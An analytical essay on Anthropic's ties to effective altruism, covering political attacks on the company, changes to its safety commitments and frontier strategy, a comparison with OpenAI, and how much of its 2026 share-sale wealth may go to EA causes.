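The disavowals failed because the ties were so easy to document. The adviser could have assembled nearly every fact about the Amodeis in the memo from an afternoon's reading, and two and a half years of declining the label had not stopped Hegseth from using it. It is less clear that evasive answers invited people to document the ties, as one reading of these events suggests.

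The second half, that evasion provoked the attacks, has much less support. If it had, officials would presumably have quoted the evasions and called them lies, as the EA Forum's critics did in 2025. None of the officials' remarks reported here does so. Hegseth complained that Anthropic was hiding behind effective altruism, not that it was hiding its connection to it. The more candid interview with Time, published less than two weeks after his post, didn't spare the company from attack in September.

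On the other reading, open affiliation would have made things worse. The adviser could not tie Amodei directly to shrimp, veganism and digital minds, but a quotation in which Amodei called himself an effective altruist would have supplied the link. The label was also unusually damaging with the adviser's audience. Rethink Priorities found that Americans who can explain EA mostly like it, but the adviser was not writing for them.

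Anthropic could decline the label, but it couldn't stop effective altruists from supporting it in public. Members of the movement disagreed about whether they should as soon as Hegseth posted. The most popular reply on the forum was from someone who had "never been more proud" to be part of the movement. Another member thought such comments were virtue signalling, and argued that EA already had a public relations problem with half the American political spectrum, which its members seemed to be planning to make worse. Others answered that Anthropic had gone to great lengths to work with the administration, supplying the military through a partner close to it, and had got nothing in return. In March Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours devoted a podcast episode, transcribed in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), to defending the company against what he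 called attempted "corporate murder".

The timing of the attacks suggests that the choice of words may not have mattered much in either direction, because the attacks followed disagreements about policy. Trump's officials were attacking EA in February, when Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms, and in September, by which time Amodei was calling for a slowdown. In June, Trump had softened, although Anthropic's early history had not changed.

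Whether a denial helps a company also depends on how many people later learn of the ties it denied. Suppose, hypothetically, that an audience's trust in a company is 60 out of 100 after the denial and falls to 35 among those who later learn of the ties, while a frank admission would have left everyone's trust at 50. If a fifth of the audience learns of the ties, average trust after the denial is 55, higher than after an admission. If four fifths do, it is 40. Denial and admission lead to the same average trust when 40% of the audience learns of the ties. Few readers of a magazine profile will look up old pledges and board lists, but everyone who reads a memo about them will see the evidence.

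Nobody has published the real numbers, but an experiment could supply them. Researchers would show the memo's claims to congressional staff, investors and ordinary voters, along with a randomly chosen response from the company (a denial, a partial admission like the one in Time, an open embrace or silence). They would then measure trust in the company before and after people saw the documents. The first reading would gain strong support if the denial did worst once the documents were out, and the second would if the open embrace did worst even then.

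The adviser's drafts and notes would help answer another part of the question, whether Anthropic's denials prompted someone to look into its ties. A comparison with a company that acknowledged similar ties would help more, but there isn't one. The closest case is Open Philanthropy, which worked openly with the movement for years. Sacks attacked it anyway, but as a grant-maker it had no military contract to lose.

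## Effects on lab strategy, up to Anthropic's share sale

Trump's officials attacked Anthropic, assuming that effective altruism still guided it. Some AI safety researchers suspected instead that the company had given up the movement's ideas along with the name. Anthropic's conduct after 2022 is better evidence of its beliefs than what its leaders called themselves. Three explanations could account for that conduct.

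| Explanation | What should have happened to safety commitments | What should have happened to giving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the communication changed | Anthropic keeps them, including the most expensive | Founders and staff go on supporting EA causes |
| The aims changed as well | Anthropic stops paying any serious price for safety | Founders and staff lose interest in those causes |
| Commercial growth caused both changes | Anthropic pays prices it can afford but drops promises that threaten its growth | Giving continues, because it doesn't slow the company down |

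The growth explanation also predicts that a company with weaker ties to EA would change in similar ways. For all three, the commitments that are hardest to keep are the most informative, because a company might keep easy ones for publicity, whatever its leaders believe.

Effective altruists have no agreed policy for AI companies against which to measure Anthropic. They have disagreed for years about whether anyone should build frontier models, and those who accept the case for building them wouldn't see a faster release schedule as a betrayal. A fairer test is whether Anthropic still treated catastrophic risk as a reason to make sacrifices.

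The timing suggests that Anthropic's aims did not change, at least at first, when its founders distanced themselves from effective altruism. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying on a 2023 New York Times podcast that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". That September, two months after Kevin Roose reported that the Amodeis rejected the label, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which made developing more capable models conditional on adequate safeguards. It announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust the same autumn. The founders would probably not have taken on new commitments about catastrophic risk if they had just stopped caring about it.

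### What Anthropic kept

The trust kept its main power through the share sale. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven cofounders also received a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He thought the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

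The trust's survival is weak evidence about Anthropic's aims, because a company can easily keep a trust that rarely blocks anything. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), where she expected the real test of the company's mission to come when public benefit conflicts with profit.

Anthropic also paid for work that interests effective altruists more than it interests most customers. It hired someone to lead research on model welfare, and in late 2025 it recruited Joe Carlsmith to work on Claude's character. Leaders who had lost interest in such questions would have had little reason to make these hires, although a few salaries are a trivial expense for a company of this size.

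Warnings of catastrophe continued too, though their tone depended on the audience. In September 2026 Amodei warned that large groups of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus Anthropic filed the next month mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thought the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

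Other readers were more alarmed. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, counted 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the filing's 409 pages. He quoted Anthropic's warning that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own development until afterwards, and might then be unable to assess or reduce the risks. Chakravorti (2026), in the opinion article *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else.

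Companies have to tell investors what could go wrong, and lawyers write these passages partly to prevent lawsuits, so the warnings in a prospectus, whether strong or bland, are poor evidence of what a company's leaders believe. Amodei was still making frightening predictions under his own name a few weeks earlier, so the prospectus's milder tone seems to reflect its different audience more than a change in his views.

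On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The phrase is consistent with longtermism, but the cover does not mention effective altruism, and the movement is not among the ten main points Mowshowitz took from the filing. Anthropic's funding announcements from before FTX collapsed did not mention effective altruism either.

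### Promises about the frontier

Anthropic's early plans for releasing models changed more. Some people who talked to Amodei in Anthropic's first years came away believing that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the first investors, reportedly understood this to be a policy. Critics of the company report that Nishad Singh, the FTX executive who invested in 2022, had the same impression.

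The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave the most precise account of the promise, based on a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, shortly before FTX collapsed. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to move first. On this account, the promise restricted only what Anthropic released.

Anthropic confirmed the practice in its own writing but made no such promise there. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and had put safety research ahead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. Helen Toner praised this restraint in the paper that angered Sam Altman. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company described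 as advancing the frontier.

Some employees later said that staying behind had only been a priority at the time, never an explicit commitment. They may be right, since people often mistake a plan for a promise, and nobody has published a record of the conversations. But at least two of the people who reportedly heard a commitment were investors, and a company should be especially clear with investors about plans that matter to them. Critics complain both that the strategy changed and that Anthropic never plainly announced the change.

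The 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy is easier to establish. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. According to Calvin, the third version of the policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't provide enough assurance about the risks. He added that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. By Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and didn't dispute that Anthropic had made them.

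The promise to stop alone was potentially the most expensive one Anthropic had made, and its removal is the best evidence that more than communication changed. The removal also fits the growth explanation well. In spring 2022, with a tiny staff and no product on sale, Anthropic could hold back a model without losing much money. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate, and Anthropic needs to keep selling better models to meet them.

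### The "race to the top" and its critics

Amodei answered Calvin at length in October 2026. He said that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which it raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He argued that this works far better if the company setting the example is at the frontier, and called that "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". If he learned it from experience, he may have kept the strategy while changing his mind about what it required, which would reconcile his claim of consistency with what Gwern remembered from 2022.

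He then listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that helped safety and cost it business. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported two of them: holding back the Mythos model for four months and refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control. The others included strong safeguards against biological weapons, support for California's SB 53 and for export controls, and the company's clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions were expensive, though he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

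The list is fairly good evidence against a complete change of aims. The Pentagon dispute alone put a $200 million agreement and much other business at risk, and Anthropic could have ended the dispute by accepting the department's terms. Leaders who cared only about growth would probably have done so. But none of the sacrifices required Anthropic to give up its place at the frontier, which the growth explanation predicts it would refuse to do.

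In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why he builds AI. He rejected the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, so people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

Critics can accept all of this and still reject the strategy, because a company at the frontier also makes its competitors hurry. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic. If its good example cut that by a fifth, to 8%, and the extra competition then raised it by a quarter, the chance would be back at 10% and Anthropic would not have reduced the risk. Amodei's examples of safeguards concern only the benefit of a good example. To defend the race to the top, he also needs to estimate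 how much the extra competition raises the risk, which is much harder to measure.

The strategy also has no obvious stopping point. If Anthropic does good only while it is at the frontier, almost anything that keeps it there counts as serving safety, including two items on Calvin's list, $500 billion in computing deals and a custom chip team. Amodei called these ordinary business and pointed out that they came before his call to slow the industry down. Calvin also quoted a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". By contrast, Gwern's understanding in 2022 was that the company planned to release second-best models for the sake of safety.

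Anthropic's business plan strengthens this criticism. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the plan depends on using AI to build better AI, that the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails at this, and that it will not slow down alone. Days after the filing, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

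Amodei reasonably answers that a pause by one company would give the lead to others who might take less care. Someone can want everyone to slow down and still think that slowing down alone would do more harm than good. But if competitors copy Anthropic when it adopts a safety policy, they may also copy it when it weakens one, and the revised policy gives them an excuse to make the same exception.

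In the autumn of 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Calvin said the bill would override significant parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language, and that some of Amodei's newer ideas about pacing were not yet ready for a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

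Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that staying at the frontier is a commercial necessity for a company that wants to be listened to but lacks a technology giant's resources. He thought the real conflict was between Anthropic's work as a neutral source of information about AI and its political campaigning, and he predicted that it might fund Public First, a political group that favours AI safeguards. Anthropic has since given $40 million to Public First Action. Leicht's account doesn't depend on a loss of belief or on FTX, because anyone who wanted influence over AI and thought it required a leading model would have behaved in much the same way.

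### What "independence" changed at OpenAI

OpenAI's case is harder to interpret because so much else was happening at the company. After a senior executive wrote in November 2023 that the company needed more "independence", two directors with well-documented roles in EA organisations left the board. Six months later, OpenAI dissolved the team that worked on controlling very powerful AI. Taken alone, these events might suggest that OpenAI had set out to remove EA's influence on its strategy.

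Each event has a better explanation. The directors left because they had failed to remove a chief executive whom nearly all the staff supported. Jan Leike, who led the dissolved team, complained that products were taking priority over safety, and ChatGPT had created the pressure to put products first a year before the executive's message. OpenAI had turned commercial even earlier, setting up a for-profit arm in 2019 while Holden Karnofsky held the board seat that came with Open Philanthropy's grant.

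OpenAI's later restructuring is also poor evidence of a break with EA, because its new legal form does not specify which philosophy directors should use. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, as ABC News notes, but Anthropic chose the same form when its ties to the movement were much closer.

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, to its board and its safety committee. A deliberate policy of independence from EA should have kept out someone with his history in the movement. The executive's wish may have affected how OpenAI answered reporters and whom it considered as directors in the weeks after the crisis. Showing that it affected which models OpenAI built or how it tested them would require internal records that connect those decisions to EA.

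The similarities between the two companies partly support the growth explanation. Leike's complaint about OpenAI in 2024 closely resembles Calvin's about Anthropic in 2026, although only Anthropic had taken most of its early money from people connected with EA. Kreps wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, would lead both companies to rethink their safeguards. But Mowshowitz remarked that OpenAI had stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic still supported them, which suggests that leaders' beliefs still make some difference. It is impossible to say how much from comparing only two companies.

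### The money from the share sale

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed at $97.17 on the first day and $87.64 on the third. Three groups of shares may go to charity.

The founders' shares are worth the most. Amodei announced in a January 2026 essay that all seven cofounders would give away 80% of their wealth, and according to the prospectus, the pledge covers their equity in Anthropic. They hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At $83 a share, 80% of those shares would be worth $112 billion. However, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in the prospectus.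 The founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom, and most of their shares could stay locked up for up to a year after the sale.

The founders could give the shares away without losing control, because a founder needs to keep only 2% of the ordinary shares he or she owned at the time of the sale to have a say in the special 50.1% vote. This makes the promise easier to keep and less of a sacrifice than its size suggests.

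Employees' pledges are firmer. About half of the staff take part in a donation scheme in which Anthropic adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and the company would add about $53 billion. If every pledge is matched at one of those two rates, these figures imply that longer-serving employees pledged roughly 65% of the employees' total. They are also the most likely to have come from EA or the AI safety community, so a large part of this money may belong to people who know the movement well.

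Many employees put their gifts into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts in which the donor gives up the money immediately and later recommends which charities should get it. The law sets no minimum annual payout, so a gift can sit in an account for years.

Anthropic itself has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the sale price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add more if the company's value rises far enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported the company's claim that the fund and the earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. The published share counts and TechCrunch's estimates add up to almost 18%, which is close to that claim. Shareholders bear some of the cost. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* described a large non-cash expense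 in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors.

Nobody knows how much of this will reach EA causes (the global health, animal welfare, AI safety and movement-building work that EA grant-makers support). The table gives one possible answer for the first ten years. Its dollar values use the $83 price, but both columns of percentages are invented.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Part paid out in ten years | Part of that going to EA causes | Amount for EA causes |
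| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | 50% | 25% | $14 billion |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $66 billion | 75% | 40% | $20 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | 50% | 10% | $3.5 billion |

The total is about $37 billion, or $3.7 billion a year. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). On these assumptions, Anthropic's money would flow more than five times as fast. If the founders revoked their pledges, the total would drop to about $23 billion. If they kept them but the share price and every percentage going to EA causes halved, it would drop to about $9 billion, still more than Coefficient Giving has directed so far.

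The Public Benefit Fund gets a low percentage because Anthropic's own giving doesn't look much like EA. The company says the fund could support non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, and that it might help workers affected by AI. Anthropic has separately promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help homeless and poor people, and a firefighters' toy programme. Effective altruists usually advise donors to look beyond nearby causes like these. Anthropic also has reasons to give that are unrelated to EA, including angry neighbours and a worried workforce.

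The founders may not follow EA closely either. In his January essay, Amodei defended the 80% promise mainly as a response to inequality, because he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Pollard reports that, according to the US treasury secretary, at least one founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. An effective altruist would struggle to defend that donation as cost-effective, though it might improve relations with an administration that had spent the year attacking the company.

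Yet the founders' interest in comparing charities is old and apparently sincere. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder, has described sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and talking about how to thoroughly investigate which causes "could do the most good". People at Anthropic were evidently more comfortable discussing this idea than using the name effective altruism. Kaplan told the story publicly in April 2025, weeks after *Wired* quoted Daniela Amodei calling effective altruism a bit of an outdated term.

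EA organisations are preparing for the money. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work to follow. Coefficient Giving's founders, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. But charities that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff, including those that are supposed to criticise the company, still have a reason to want a high share price.

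### Commentators who see EA's return

Two opinion writers treated the sale as a victory for the movement. Shultz, who disapproved, argued that it had enriched people who were open effective altruists, "hiding in plain sight", or at least curious. He compared the Amodeis' denials with their GiveWell history and the 2017 wedding page, and concluded that the siblings were "full of it". His strongest evidence comes from Jasmine Sun, who talked to dozens of Anthropic employees for the New York Times and found that when they discussed the sale, they mostly talked about where to donate their stock.

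In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, the philosopher Stock (2026) writes that being an effective altruist is not compulsory at Anthropic but "probably helps". She mentions a former employee who remembered an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer, so he said yes. If his memory is accurate, Anthropic at one time wanted recruits to make something close to the Giving What We Can pledge, but at more than six times that pledge's rate. Stock doubts that such intentions will survive wealth, because people who reason about the general good can often persuade themselves that their own comfort serves it.

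Both writers dislike EA, and both are rather quick to treat generous employees as members of the movement. A person can pledge stock because Anthropic will double or quadruple the gift, and then send all of it to a university or a church. The first large payments from employees' accounts will be better evidence than the conversations, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare and could gain a lot if Shultz is right. He told Pollard that he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, and that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.
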